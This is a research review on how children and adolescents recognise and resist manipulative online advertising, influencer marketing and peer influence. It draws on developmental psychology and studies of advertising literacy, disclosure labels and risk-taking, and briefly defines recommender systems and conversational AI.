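# Children, Adolescents and Manipulative Online Content: Developmental Vulnerability and the Design of Platforms and AI

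## What makes influence manipulative, and which abilities help a person resist it?

Children and adolescents spend much of their time online with videos, games and apps whose makers usually want them to buy something or keep paying attention. Some of this influence is ordinary advertising, but some works through concealment, pressure or a weakness the makers know about, and is commonly called manipulation. Philosophers disagree about exactly what manipulation is, and developmental psychologists study when people acquire the abilities that help them resist it.

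A typical case is "Nutella Breakfast Party", a 2018 video in which the YouTuber Alfie Deyes celebrates World Nutella Day with his family. A small "#ad" sits in the corner of the screen for ten seconds while he explains that Nutella approached him about making a video together. His girlfriend, also a YouTuber, and his relatives then make Nutella muffins, and Deyes shows off a padded, jar-shaped seat that the brand gave him. Coates, Hardman and colleagues (2020), in *It’s Just Addictive People That Make Addictive Videos*, showed six minutes of the video to 24 children aged 10 and 11 in Liverpool and discussed it with them in groups of four. The children understood that the video was meant to persuade them and believed they could resist. Most were sceptical, though less so of YouTubers they knew. *Impact of Thin-Ideals in Influencer Posts Promoting Healthy vs. Unhealthy Foods* describes an experiment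 that gives reason to doubt that children can resist such videos. Children aged 9 to 11 who watched a YouTuber promote an unhealthy snack then ate more of it than of the alternative on offer, whether or not the video carried an advertising label.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does. Deyes is persuading, and so is a parent who explains why teeth need brushing. Philosophers often use the word only for giving reasons, but much advertising gives none. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, for example through concealment, pressure or the use of a known weakness.

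That definition is deliberately loose because nobody has found a tighter one that holds up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews several candidates, including the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would meet this test if it worked the way people imagine. Taken literally, though, the test excludes nearly everything people complain about, since someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it first. If the test covers any influence other than argument, then showing someone a graphic picture of what smoking does counts as manipulation, and so does dressing up for a job interview.

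Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in the way they decide. Influence is covert when its targets are unaware of it and could not easily discover it. The vulnerabilities may be common, such as the habit of following the crowd, or specific to one person at one moment. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report that, according to internal Facebook documents, the company could work out from posts and activity when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said that it had never used this to target advertisements.

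Another account does not require manipulation to be hidden. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed that manipulation means deceiving people or playing on a supposed weakness of theirs, and a person can do the second openly.

Suppose a game shows its mascot in tears whenever a child taps "quit". The child knows the tears are a trick to keep people playing, but feels bad anyway and plays another round. Rudinow would call this manipulation if the makers were counting on the child being too soft-hearted to resist. Susser and colleagues would call it at most a failed attempt, because they think people can take an influence into account once they know about it. They suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually covert guilt-tripping that was noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nagging and peer pressure as counterexamples to this view, since adolescents who press a friend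 to smoke do so openly.

The hiddenness account looks weak for children because it assumes that a person who sees an influence can also weigh it, and it is unclear whether a seven-year-old can. This is a good reason to count pressure and exploiting a known weakness as manipulation, alongside concealment. But the definition then becomes a list of alternatives with no stated common feature. Robert Noggle has suggested a possible one, that the manipulator induces a mistake in each case. Trickery produces a false belief or a misplaced feeling, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. If Noggle is right, a person can fail to resist either by misreading the situation or by reading it correctly and giving in.

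Whether influence is hidden also depends on the viewer. An adult who knows that "#ad" marks a paid promotion can recognize one from the label, but a child who has never learned the convention cannot.

### What resistance requires

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) gives the standard account of what that child lacks. Persuasion knowledge is what a person knows about who tries to influence them, why and by what tactics. Advertising literacy is the same knowledge applied to advertising. In the model, people build up persuasion knowledge over time and use it to cope with attempts to persuade them. When a viewer first recognises something as a tactic, its meaning changes. A friendly chat over breakfast becomes a sponsor's message, and the viewer can revise their opinion of both the spread and Deyes.

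Coping with persuasion includes more than refusing it. A shopper may recognise a sales tactic and think better of the seller for it. Research on children, however, has mostly treated persuasion knowledge as a defence. *Advertising and Young People’s Critical Reasoning Abilities*, a systematic review, summarises the persuasion knowledge model as a claim about what people need in order to resist persuasion.

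Knowledge alone gives little protection against manipulation. Moses (2009), in *Research on Child Development*, distinguishes between having a concept, seeing that it applies to the case at hand, and acting on it. To resist manipulation, a person must notice the attempt, understand its purpose, remember this at the right moment, and then hold back their first response.

Noticing takes attention and the most basic persuasion knowledge, which is knowing what an advertisement looks like. Moses sees little reason to doubt that even young preschoolers can tell a television commercial from a programme, though they may do it by the length or the sound effects. Those cues are missing when the advertisement is the programme, as at Deyes's breakfast, or in an advergame, an online game built around a brand. Moses also doubts that experience with one medium carries over quickly to the next. So people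 do not master this step at any particular age, and Coates and colleagues point out that even adults can find influencer marketing hard to recognise.

Grasping the purpose depends on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think, want and intend. By two, children understand that other people may want different things. At four or five they can reason about someone else's false belief, and between five and seven they begin to handle beliefs about beliefs. From this timetable Moses predicts when a child could first understand each layer of marketing:

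- by three, that the seller wants to sell something;
- from four to six, that the seller is trying to change what the viewer wants and believes;
- from six to eight, that the seller is therefore giving a one-sided picture.

These are the earliest ages predicted by theory, for simple advertisements with obvious cues. Only studies of children watching advertising can show when most children develop these abilities.

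Children may understand all this and still not think of it when they need it. Recalling it depends partly on executive function, the mental abilities used to hold information in mind, resist impulses and switch attention. According to *Inhibitory control moderates the relation between advertising literacy activation and advertising susceptibility* (Hoek, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2020), children under 12 can recall such knowledge, but only when something prompts them, such as a banner announcing a commercial break. Enjoyment makes it harder to recall. *Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects* (2011) argues that modern advertising appeals mainly to feeling, so children give it little thought and don't use what they know about advertising.

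The last step needs inhibitory control, the part of executive function that suppresses an unwanted response. Hoek and colleagues describe it as "stop-and-think": the child first pulls attention away from the appealing message, then checks the desire it has stirred up. They tested this on 48 Dutch children aged 10 to 13, who saw television commercials in one session and clips from a children's news programme in another, a week apart. Indirect tasks measured whether advertising knowledge had come to mind, how well each child could withhold a response, and how strongly the products attracted them. Having the knowledge in mind went with a stronger attraction to the products among children with poor inhibitory control, but a weaker one among those with good control. When the researchers asked the children directly how much they wanted the products, neither factor made a difference. With so few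 children, the study supports a plausible mechanism but does not establish it.

Executive function is slow to mature. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) pooled four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35 and 17 tasks. Performance improved quickly between ages 10 and 15, more slowly until 18, and settled at adult levels between 18 and 20.

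Most tests of this kind measure cold cognition, which is reasoning in calm conditions. Hot cognition, which is reasoning under emotion, time pressure or the eyes of peers, may develop at a different rate. *The Role of Affective Control in Emotion Regulation During Adolescence* presents results from a 2016 experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which people had to withhold a response in a neutral state, while expecting an unpleasant noise, or while expecting to win money. Performance rose with age in a straight line in the neutral state, but followed a curve under threat or excitement. It is therefore safer to read "18 to 20" as the age for calm conditions. Whether teenagers are easier to influence than adults is a separate question.

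Resistance also requires motivation, which Coates and colleagues list as a separate condition, drawing on a model of how children defend themselves against food marketing. A child who is fond of Deyes may be capable of every step and still not want to resist him.

The other, more serious problem is that all four steps assume the child consciously notices something. Nairn (2009) argues in *Changing the Rules of the Game* that much marketing works without this. If a child keeps seeing Shrek on a yogurt pot, the child comes to associate good feelings about the film with the yogurt, whatever he or she believes about advertisers. Nairn concludes that regulators should stop looking for the age at which children are ready and ask which techniques work without awareness. However, the evidence was mostly from adults, and Nairn acknowledged that nobody had yet tested how well children can override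 such effects. Adults can do so to some extent if they are not tired or rushed and have reason to suspect that something is trying to influence them. This makes noticing more important, but the other steps still matter.

### Exposure, susceptibility and harm

The claim that children are especially vulnerable to manipulation can mean that they encounter influence attempts more often (exposure), that those attempts sway them more easily (susceptibility), or that they fare worse as a result (harm).

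Exposure, susceptibility and harm can each occur without the others. A fifteen-year-old football fan may see betting advertisements at every match without ever wanting to bet, and so be exposed but neither susceptible nor harmed. A ten-year-old whose favourite YouTuber persuades her to take up swimming is susceptible but benefits. A frightening video can upset a child without persuading the child of anything.

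Claims about exposure, susceptibility and harm each need their own evidence. A count of the advertisements in children's videos measures only exposure. The snack experiment measured susceptibility over a single sitting, and eating a few extra sweets is hardly harmful, though the same effect repeated for years might be. Age comparisons are easy to get wrong. Older children may well be better at recognising advertising, but Nairn quotes a large review of food advertising that found no support for the common belief that younger children are more influenced by it.

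Separating harm from manipulation is a choice. Susser and colleagues regard interference with people's decisions as a harm in itself, even when it benefits them. Their example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, which they think is plausibly manipulative and possibly justified. Their point about autonomy is strong, and few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it leaves its target worse off. But if being manipulated already counts as being harmed, no study could find that a manipulative feature did children no harm. A narrower definition, which doesn't count the manipulation itself as harm, lets researchers test whether such a feature harms children.

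### Recommender systems and conversational AI

Much of a young person's exposure now depends on a recommender system, software that chooses and orders the items a user sees. It records what the user watches, skips and likes, estimates how the user would respond to each item it could show next, and ranks the items largely by those estimates. The user's reaction then becomes new data. Crepax and Mühlberg (2022), in *Upgrading the protection of children from manipulative and addictive strategies*, describe the same loop in online games, where records of play feed a profile that shapes what the game offers the player next. The company chooses the software's goal, such as viewing time or purchases, but a particular child may see a particular video without anyone having intended it. Definitions of manipulation that require intent are therefore hard to apply here. The philosopher Michael Klenk's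 definition fits better because it requires only that the influencer disregarded whether they were giving people good reasons.

Conversational AI is software that replies to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next, and that developers have trained further to give the kinds of answer they want. A recommender system mostly selects from things other people have made, whereas a chatbot composes each new reply for one reader, based on everything that reader has typed so far in the conversation and sometimes in earlier ones. A chatbot used or built for friendship, emotional support or romance is called a companion chatbot.

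## When do children recognise persuasion, and does recognising it protect them?

Since the late 1960s, psychologists have asked children what advertisements are for, nearly always using television commercials. Governments and companies have used the answers to decide whom advertisers may target, on the assumption that a child who understands an advertisement can resist it. Researchers broadly agree on the order in which children come to understand advertising, but not on the ages. The assumption that understanding brings resistance has much less support.

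### What children understand, and when

Much of the disagreement about when children recognise persuasion comes from confusing two things they might understand. Selling intent is the advertiser's aim of getting people to buy the product. Persuasive intent is the aim of doing so by changing what people want and believe. A girl who says "they want us to buy burgers" has grasped selling intent, and one who says "they want us to think burgers make you popular" has grasped persuasive intent as well. Understanding persuasive intent ought to matter more for resistance, since only a child who knows that someone is trying to change her wishes has a reason to question them.

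Before children can recognise an advertisement as persuasion, they have to tell it apart from the programme. The *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children* (Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues, 2004) reviewed the television research for the American Psychological Association (APA) and concluded that children under four or five do not consistently make this distinction, even when the channel announces the break. From that age they usually can, but they rely on surface features, saying for example that commercials are shorter or funnier.

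Children take longer to understand the purpose of advertising. According to the Advertising Association's *Children and commercial communications* (2011), a literature review that the British advertising industry commissioned, Caroline Oates, Mark Blades and Barrie Gunter of Sheffield University found that none of the six-year-olds they studied talked about advertising in terms of persuasion, while a quarter of the eight-year-olds and a third of the ten-year-olds did. Oates, Blades and colleagues (2003), in *Children's understanding of television advertising*, report the same pattern from focus groups and conclude that earlier researchers had overestimated children's understanding.

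Carter, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Children's understanding of the selling versus persuasive intent of junk food advertising*, measured the two kinds of understanding separately. They showed a McDonald's television commercial to 594 children aged 4 to 12 from ten primary schools in Perth, Western Australia. The children indicated its purpose by choosing pictures, and discussed it in groups of three or four. A majority recognised selling intent by the age of seven or eight, and 90% did by eleven or twelve, but only 40% of this oldest group recognised persuasive intent.

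Dutch children fall in between. Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg (2009), in *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?*, report from their earlier work that understanding of selling intent grows from about age eight, while understanding of persuasive intent rises noticeably only at about ten. The lowest figures come from Belgium, where researchers judged that 1% of children aged seven to nine and 12% of those aged ten to twelve understood persuasion.

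The Belgian study is one of 38 articles in the systematic review *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities*. In eight of the studies that compared age groups, older children understood advertising better. In four, age made no reliable difference, and in one the younger teenagers did better than the older ones. Understanding usually improves with age, but age is only a rough guide to what a particular child knows.

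### Why the tests disagree

The difference between 12% and 40% among children of nearly the same age is too large to attribute to nationality, and much of it probably reflects how researchers questioned the children.

Researchers have traditionally asked children open-ended questions, such as why television shows commercials, which favours children who talk well. A six-year-old may sense that an advertisement is trying to win her over but be unable to say so. The psychologist Brian Young has suggested that recognising persuasive intent, as researchers measure it, may depend on how well a child can put feelings into words. Multiple-choice and picture tests remove that obstacle but let a child score by guessing. Rozendaal and colleagues note that researchers who used these easier formats found considerably more understanding, and that most of them did not correct for guessing.

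Their own survey shows how hard the problem is to avoid. They played each child three commercials and asked after each one whether it wanted them to buy the product, and whether it wanted them to like it. On average, the children said yes 2.47 times out of three for buying and 1.88 times for liking. Random guessing would average 1.5. Because "yes" was always the right answer, a child who always agreed with adults would score three. The liking score is therefore weak evidence that these children understood persuasion.

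It is also debatable whether "wants you to like it" captures persuasive intent. In *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses*, children answered similar questions about a Nutella commercial on a four-point scale of certainty. On average, they were surer that the commercial was meant to make them buy the spread (3.39) than to make them like it (2.92). A child can agree that Nutella's makers want people to like Nutella without suspecting that the commercial leaves anything out.

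The Sheffield and Perth researchers both used group discussion, which has a different weakness because a child can copy the first speaker's answer.

The age at which children appear to recognise persuasion can vary by several years depending on the method, so no single age is very reliable. There is stronger evidence that children understand selling before persuading. Four research teams in the systematic review compared the two in children aged 4 to 12, using different advertisements and questions, and all four found that children were more aware that advertisements try to sell than that they try to persuade.

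### The "magic age"

Wilcox and colleagues held that a mature viewer knows that the advertiser sees things differently, wants to persuade, and is biased for that reason. The viewer also knows to read a biased message more warily than a neutral one. The researchers concluded that most children under seven or eight don't even recognise the intent to persuade, and so take most claims as truthful. They argued that advertising to these children is "inherently unfair" because it exploits that gap, and asked the government to restrict it. The Federal Trade Commission had considered a ban in the late 1970s, based on much the same kind of evidence, but dropped it under pressure from Congress.

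This argument is about fairness to young children. A company that directs a sales pitch at someone who cannot recognise one is taking advantage of them, whether or not recognising it would help them resist. The argument does not show that older children are safe. Wilcox and colleagues pointed out that researchers knew far less about when children recognise bias or learn to counter it, and that nobody had established the age at which the special vulnerability ends.

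Companies and regulators have often read the evidence as if it identified an age at which children acquire a defence against persuasion and become fair targets. Nairn calls this the search for a "magic age". She traces it to the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory that children's thinking develops in fixed stages, and to a 1999 review by Deborah Roedder John, which divided young consumers into stages running from 3 to 7, 7 to 11 and 11 to 16. Coca-Cola and Cadbury have cited children's cognitive defences to justify a promise not to target those under 12. Sweden banned television advertising to children under 12, partly because of a report by the researcher Erling Bjurström, although he had written that some children understand advertising earlier. In Britain, by 2009, one set of rules on junk-food advertising protected children up to 16, while part of another protected them only until the end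 of primary school. Nairn says a real developmental threshold should not vary so much between countries, or between two rulebooks in the same country.

Moses, who set out the argument with D. A. Baldwin in 2005, objects that the task force's cut-off may be too late. The development of theory of mind suggests that children could understand an advertisement's various purposes some years earlier. He argues that by seven or eight they probably have every concept they need, and that if they still fail with real advertisements, the cause is more likely to be difficulty in using those concepts. Children have to look past music and animation, keep in mind facts about price and quality that go by quickly, and follow their own better judgement in the shop. All of these skills draw on executive function, which goes on developing for another decade.

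Moses and the task force disagree less than it seems, because he predicts the earliest age at which any child might understand a simple advertisement, while they describe when most children understand ordinary ones. They still differ on why an eleven-year-old in Perth doesn't mention persuasion. Moses would say she has the idea but nothing brought it to mind, whereas the task force's reasoning suggests that her idea of persuasion is still incomplete.

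Lapierre's *Development and Persuasion Processing* (2013) studied 79 American children aged 6 to 9 and their parents. Children with a less developed theory of mind were less likely to understand why television shows advertisements, while age made no significant difference. This is some evidence that some children in this age range still seem to lack the concepts, and that Moses's claim that children have them all by seven or eight is a little early for children who develop more slowly. The sample is too small to estimate how many do.

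If the task force is right, a child who reaches the necessary stage no longer needs protection on these grounds. Moses sees no such moment, and proposes that policymakers look instead at how firmly children hold their concepts, when they can use them, and whether they act on them.

### Does understanding weaken the effect?

To test whether understanding advertising protects children, researchers need to measure three things in the same children: how much advertising they see, how well they understand it, and how much they want the advertised products. If understanding protects them, the link between seeing advertising and wanting the products should be weaker among children who understand more. For decades, some researchers charted understanding by age and others measured the effects of advertising, but few studied the two together.

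Rozendaal and colleagues studied 296 pupils aged 8 to 12 at three Dutch schools in 2007. They estimated each child's exposure to advertising by asking how often the child watched six programmes that had commercials around them. They also asked how often the child had wanted each of seven kinds of product, including toys, food and ringtones, after seeing it advertised. Children who saw more advertising wanted more, and exposure accounted for about a tenth of the differences in wanting. Neither recognising commercials nor understanding their selling intent weakened this link.

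Among children aged ten to twelve, those who understood persuasive intent showed a weaker link between seeing advertising and wanting the advertised products, while among younger children, those who understood it showed a stronger link. Rozendaal and colleagues suggest that a commercial takes up so much of younger children's attention that they have none left to recall and apply what they know about advertising. Knowing more about advertising may even make the message easier to absorb.

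That result is interesting but fragile. The researchers tested seven ways in which age or understanding might alter the link, and only this one was statistically significant, narrowly. If none of the seven effects were real, there would still be roughly a three in ten chance of at least one appearing significant by luck. Their measure of persuasive intent was the weak one described above. The turning point at ten comes from a trend fitted across all the ages, so it should not be treated as another fixed cutoff. And a survey cannot establish cause, as Rozendaal and colleagues acknowledge. Children who want a lot of toys may seek out the programmes that advertise them.

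Lapierre's study suggests why children might understand persuasion but still fail to resist it. Children with a stronger theory of mind tended to understand it better. Children with weaker executive function asked their parents for more products, as did those who struggled to control their reactions to exciting things. This second group also argued more with their parents about what they wanted. Lapierre warns that he ran so many tests that some of the findings on executive function may be flukes. Still, the pattern fits the view that resistance depends on a series of separate abilities, and that a child can be strong in one and weak in the next.

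Another approach is to compare ages. If understanding advertising protects children from it, older children should be less influenced by it, since on average they understand more. Sonia Livingstone and Ellen Helsper's large 2006 review of food advertising, mentioned earlier, did not find that pattern. They suggested that different kinds of persuasion work at different ages, so growing knowledge affects which appeals succeed more than how well advertising works overall. But much else changes with age. Teenagers have more money and freedom than seven-year-olds, and agencies make different advertisements for them. These differences could hide a protective effect of knowledge.

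Nairn offers a more radical explanation, that much marketing works without awareness. She and the psychologist Cordelia Fine distinguish deliberate from automatic mental processes and argue that persuasion knowledge can work only on the deliberate kind. In one experiment she cites, a researcher paired the Coke and Pepsi logos with pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures, and automatic attitudes to the brands shifted in people who said they had no strong preference. In another, anti-marijuana announcements made automatic attitudes to the drug more negative but did not change stated opinions. Such experiments show that advertising can change an association without changing what people say they think, but not how much that association affects a child's choices in a shop.

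Experiments that measure understanding directly are the best available test, because they assign children at random to see the advertisement or not. *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* pooled nine experiments in which some young people saw an advertisement, mostly for unhealthy products, and others saw none or a neutral one. Advertising raised liking for the brand or product by 0.40 of a standard deviation, so the average child who saw the advertisement liked the product more than about 65 in 100 of those who had not. The results varied a great deal between experiments, and the true average could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.64. Liking a product also doesn't necessarily lead to buying or eating it.

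Seven studies in the review tested whether understanding reduced the effect on liking, and in five it did not. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because detecting that an effect differs between two groups takes many more children than detecting the effect itself, and several of these experiments were small (one had 98 teenagers).

Some studies have found that recognising persuasion can protect children. Among 125 Belgian children aged 11 to 14 who saw advertising for ice pops, those without persuasion knowledge came to like the brand more than those with it. In an Australian experiment with 175 children aged 7 to 13, those who recognised that a biscuit advertisement was trying to persuade them liked the biscuit less, but only if they also thought it was unhealthy. A child who likes biscuits and sees nothing wrong with them has no reason to refuse one just because somebody wants them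 to eat it. Persuasion knowledge may protect mainly children who already have grounds to say no, which would explain why researchers so often find no benefit when they look at all children together.

In *A Review of the Effects, Uses and Interpretations of Commercial Messages*, written for the British government, McDermott, Hastings and colleagues (2008) concluded that understanding advertising's intent does not protect children from its influence. They also warned against seeing children as helpless, citing an estimate that 80 to 90% of new food products fail within a year despite advertising. Later evidence mostly supports both points, though it would be safer to say that understanding the intent does not reliably protect children.

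### Advertising that looks like something else

Most of these findings concern commercials, which interrupt a programme and look different from it. Online, an advertisement is often a game or a chat with a likeable stranger, and the child may never ask what it is for. *Children's recognition of advertisements on television and on Web pages* argues that young children are far worse at spotting advertisements on web pages than on television.

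Moses gives several reasons to expect this. The sponsor may make no claim and just repeat a logo in the background, so there is no argument to be suspicious of. The game takes up the child's attention. A "buy" button may be one tap away, which leaves no time for the excitement to fade.

Experiments with advergames support the claim about recognition. In South Korea, 556 children aged 7 to 11 looked at pictures of a game built around a coffee chain, and fewer than half recognised it as advertising. In Australia, 156 children aged 7 to 12 played a game that promoted an unfamiliar sweet in one of three ways. Of those who watched a video advertisement in return for a reward in the game, 80% recognised the advertising, compared with 60% of those who played an advergame and 31% of those who saw only a banner. Advertisements that interrupted more were easier to spot. In an Austrian study, children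 with more persuasion knowledge were generally better at identifying an advergame as commercial, but this advantage disappeared when they were absorbed in the game.

It is less clear whether disguise also makes advertising more effective. In the largest direct comparison, researchers assigned 940 children aged 6 to 14 to play a Coco Pops game, watch a Coco Pops commercial, or see no advertising. The children who played the game showed less persuasion knowledge than those who saw the commercial, and liked the brand more. But the game lasted ten minutes and the commercial 19 seconds, so they may have liked the brand more simply because they spent more time with it. In a Dutch experiment, teenagers who played a pizza-making game with a brand's logo liked the brand no more than those who played the same game without a logo.

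Across the pooled experiments, digital and traditional advertising raised liking by almost the same amount, 0.35 and 0.36 of a standard deviation. This casts some doubt on the idea that understanding advertising protects children. They understand digital advertising less well, so it should have influenced them more if understanding gave much protection. The comparison is only suggestive, because it is between separate experiments with different products and children.

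Influencer marketing, in which a company pays someone with a large online following to feature its product, combines disguised advertising with the viewer's attachment to the influencer. Hoek, Rozendaal and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Effectiveness of a Disclosure in Activating Children's Advertising Literacy*, point out that children and adolescents are often unsure whether a video blog contains advertising. Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2020), in *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*, add that influencers come across as likeable and credible. They also examine the para-social relationship, a viewer's one-sided sense of friendship with someone on a screen, which may make a child less willing to resist the advertising.

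Several countries have issued guidelines asking influencers to disclose sponsorship, usually with a short label. The reasoning is that children have persuasion knowledge but don't use it when an advertisement is disguised, and that a label will prompt them to. For this to work, a child has to notice the label, know what it means, think of it while watching, and care enough to discount the message. The Liverpool children who recognised the Nutella breakfast as advertising managed the early steps, but a group discussion cannot show whether the video changed what they wanted.

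De Veirman, Hudders and Nelson (2019), in *What Is Influencer Marketing and How Does It Target Children?*, describe two experiments that measured children's behaviour after exposure to influencer marketing. In one, 176 children aged 9 to 11 looked at mock Instagram profiles of two popular video bloggers. The children ate more when the profiles promoted unhealthy snacks, but promoting healthy snacks made no difference, so an influencer's appeal does not transfer equally to every product.

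In the other experiment, the one with the labelled snack video, 151 children watched a YouTuber promote either something other than food, or an unhealthy snack with or without an advertising label. Children who saw the label ate 41% more of the promoted snack than the control group, whose video had nothing to do with food. The unlabelled group did not clearly differ from the control group. These results do not establish that the label made children eat more, because that would require a difference between the labelled and unlabelled groups, and with about fifty children in each, that comparison is imprecise. The experiment does provide fairly convincing evidence against the label having substantially reduced how much children ate.

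Older children are no better protected. In one experiment, a label helped adolescents understand that the content was meant to persuade them, but it did not make them less persuaded and made them more likely to remember the brand. Older teenagers are also not reliably better than younger ones at recognising sponsorship without a label. In an experiment with 406 Dutch pupils, some watched an unlabelled YouTube video sponsored by Fanta. Of these, 12- to 14-year-olds recognised the sponsorship more often than 15- and 16-year-olds.

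Drawing attention to advertising may strengthen its effect. Among the younger Dutch children, the link between seeing commercials and wanting the products was stronger in those who understood persuasion. In Hoek's small laboratory study, children with poor self-control were more attracted to the products when they had advertising knowledge in mind. A label meant to make viewers wary of a brand also draws their attention to it. None of these results is strong, and nobody has shown that they share a cause, but together they make it unsafe to assume that a label can do no harm.

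Searches for the systematic review by Packer and colleagues ended in December 2020, and less than half of what they found concerned digital formats. Researchers have also mostly tested a single video in a single sitting. They have not shown what happens when a child sees labelled promotions from a favourite influencer for two years. The child might grow more sceptical or stop noticing the labels. Packer and colleagues concluded that reducing how much advertising young people see is likely to work better than labels or classes in advertising literacy, and the experiments give good support for the conclusion about labels. There are still other reasons to require labels. Parents and regulators can use them to see who is paying, and viewers are entitled to know, whether or not it changes what they eat.

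## Are teenagers easier to influence than adults?

Most research on advertising concerns children aged 12 and under. Psychologists who study teenagers have looked mainly at how friends and classmates influence them, usually in choices about risk. In these experiments, teenagers are, on average, easier to influence than adults, but children are easier to influence than either. The evidence for the popular belief that people are easiest to influence in their teens is much weaker.

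### The dual-systems account

The best-known explanation of teenagers' susceptibility to influence is the dual-systems account. Around puberty, the brain systems that respond to rewards, including other people's approval, become more active, while the systems that restrain impulses mature more slowly, into the early twenties. In between, teenagers are strongly drawn to rewards but are still learning to hold back. *A Social Neuroscience Perspective on Adolescent Risk-Taking* (Steinberg, 2008) used this idea to explain why people take more risks as they enter adolescence and fewer as they leave it.

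If the account is right, teenagers who are calm should judge an offer about as well as adults do, but worse when the offer is exciting or urgent, or when friends are watching. Apps often reach teenagers under those conditions, with a countdown or friends' reactions on the screen.

*The Dual Systems Model*, a review that defends the model in its title, reports that sensitivity to reward rises from childhood, peaks in the late teens and then falls, while self-control improves steadily into the early twenties. The review acknowledges that the model is an oversimplification but argues that the model describes teenage risk-taking far better than earlier ones did. *Aligning social media design with adolescent brain development* (2026) applies similar reasoning to social media. It notes that the brain connections involved in regulating emotion are still maturing at 16 to 18, and that regions used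 for thinking about other people go on developing into the twenties. These findings show that the brain is still changing, but only experiments on influence can show whether a teenager with less mature connections is easier to persuade.

In one experiment, described in *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making* (Gardner and Steinberg, 2005), 306 people answered questions about risky choices and played a driving game, either alone or with two others their own age. According to *Age Differences in Resistance to Peer Influence* (Steinberg and Monahan, 2007), the presence of peers doubled risk-taking among 13- to 16-year-olds and raised it by half among students, but made no difference among adults.

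Later experiments found a much smaller effect. *Effects of peer observation on risky decision-making in adolescence* (2022) pooled 53 reports covering more than 5,000 participants. Being watched by peers raised risk-taking by 0.16 standard deviations, so the average teenager who was watched took more risks than about 56% of those who weren't. The effect was statistically significant only when the peers showed they favoured taking the risk.

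*A meta-analysis of susceptibility to peer influence effects in adolescence* (2025), from the University of Delaware, pooled 79 reports on many kinds of behaviour, with over 9,500 participants, and found an average effect of 0.47. Teenagers were more likely to do something after watching their peers do it than when peers were merely present or gave them feedback. Social media constantly shows teenagers what other people are doing, so the larger effect is probably the more relevant one. Both reviews cover only adolescents, so they cannot show that teenagers respond more than adults.

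### Comparing people of different ages

To compare ages properly, researchers have to expose everyone to the same influence. Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues (2015), in *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, did this with 563 visitors to the Science Museum in London, aged 8 to 59. Each visitor rated the risk of activities such as cycling without a helmet on a scale from 0 to 10. After each rating, they saw a randomly generated rating that they were told came from a group of teenagers or a group of adults, then rated the activity again.

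People of all ages moved towards the group's rating. Children aged 8 to 11 closed 33% of the gap, 12- to 14-year-olds 27%, 15- to 18-year-olds 18%, 19- to 25-year-olds 12%, and older adults 7%. If the group's rating was three points higher than their own, a ten-year-old would typically go up by one point and a forty-year-old by about a fifth of a point. Influence declined with age and did not peak in the teenage years. However, 12- to 14-year-olds were the only group to follow teenagers more than adults, which was the result closest to the popular image of teenagers.

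A later study only weakly supported that last result. In *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception* (2017), Knoll, Leung and colleagues repeated the experiment with 590 new visitors. The 12- to 14-year-olds again leaned towards the teenagers' ratings, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Influence fell from childhood to mid-adolescence, as before, but showed no clear decline after that. Together, the two studies give good evidence that people in their early teens are easier to influence than adults. The evidence for 15- to 18-year-olds is much less certain.

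Steinberg and Monahan asked people about themselves instead. They gave ten pairs of statements to 3,676 Americans aged 10 to 30, on topics such as going along with friends to keep them happy, and scored resistance to peers from one to four. The average rose from 2.91 at age 14 to 3.23 at 18, with no reliable change before 14 or after 18. More than half of the participants had an arrest record, but the pattern was much the same in the rest. Earlier researchers had found that susceptibility peaked at about 14, but they had mostly asked about pressure to steal, cheat or trespass. Steinberg and Monahan suspected that those answers partly reflected how much people of each age actually misbehaved.

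Self-reports can be inaccurate because people may not know how easily others sway them. Among young people in one of the samples, the resistance score was barely correlated (−0.08) with whether they changed their minds about a legal decision when told that their friends disagreed. *Neural correlates of social influence on risk perception during development* compared girls aged 12 to 14 with women aged 23 to 29. The girls adjusted their risk ratings more, yet the two groups scored about the same on the questionnaire. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference in scores.

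Researchers have recently tried to explain why people become harder to influence as they get older. Ciranka and van den Bos (2025), in *Internal uncertainty impacts social information use in risky choice across adolescence*, had 166 people in Berlin, aged 10 to 26, choose 144 times between two jars of marbles. One jar always paid 5 points. The other paid more if the player drew a blue marble and nothing otherwise. Half the time, players could see which jar somebody else had picked.

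The researchers treat each player's belief about the odds as if it were based on a number of marbles already seen, and another person's choice as extra marbles. Suppose a player has seen one blue marble and one red, and someone else's choice of the risky jar counts as one more blue. The player's estimate of the chance of winning rises from 50% to 67%. For a player who has seen ten of each, it would rise only to 52%. When players had to work out the odds from samples, the younger ones behaved as if they had seen fewer marbles. They also gave more weight to other people's choices, whatever the odds.

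Ciranka and van den Bos found no peak in susceptibility to influence during adolescence, though they had expected one. Advice to take the risk affected all ages about equally, and younger players were more responsive only to advice to play safe. If inexperience is a large part of why teenagers are influenced, following others is often sensible for them, and adults who are new to something should be easy to sway too.

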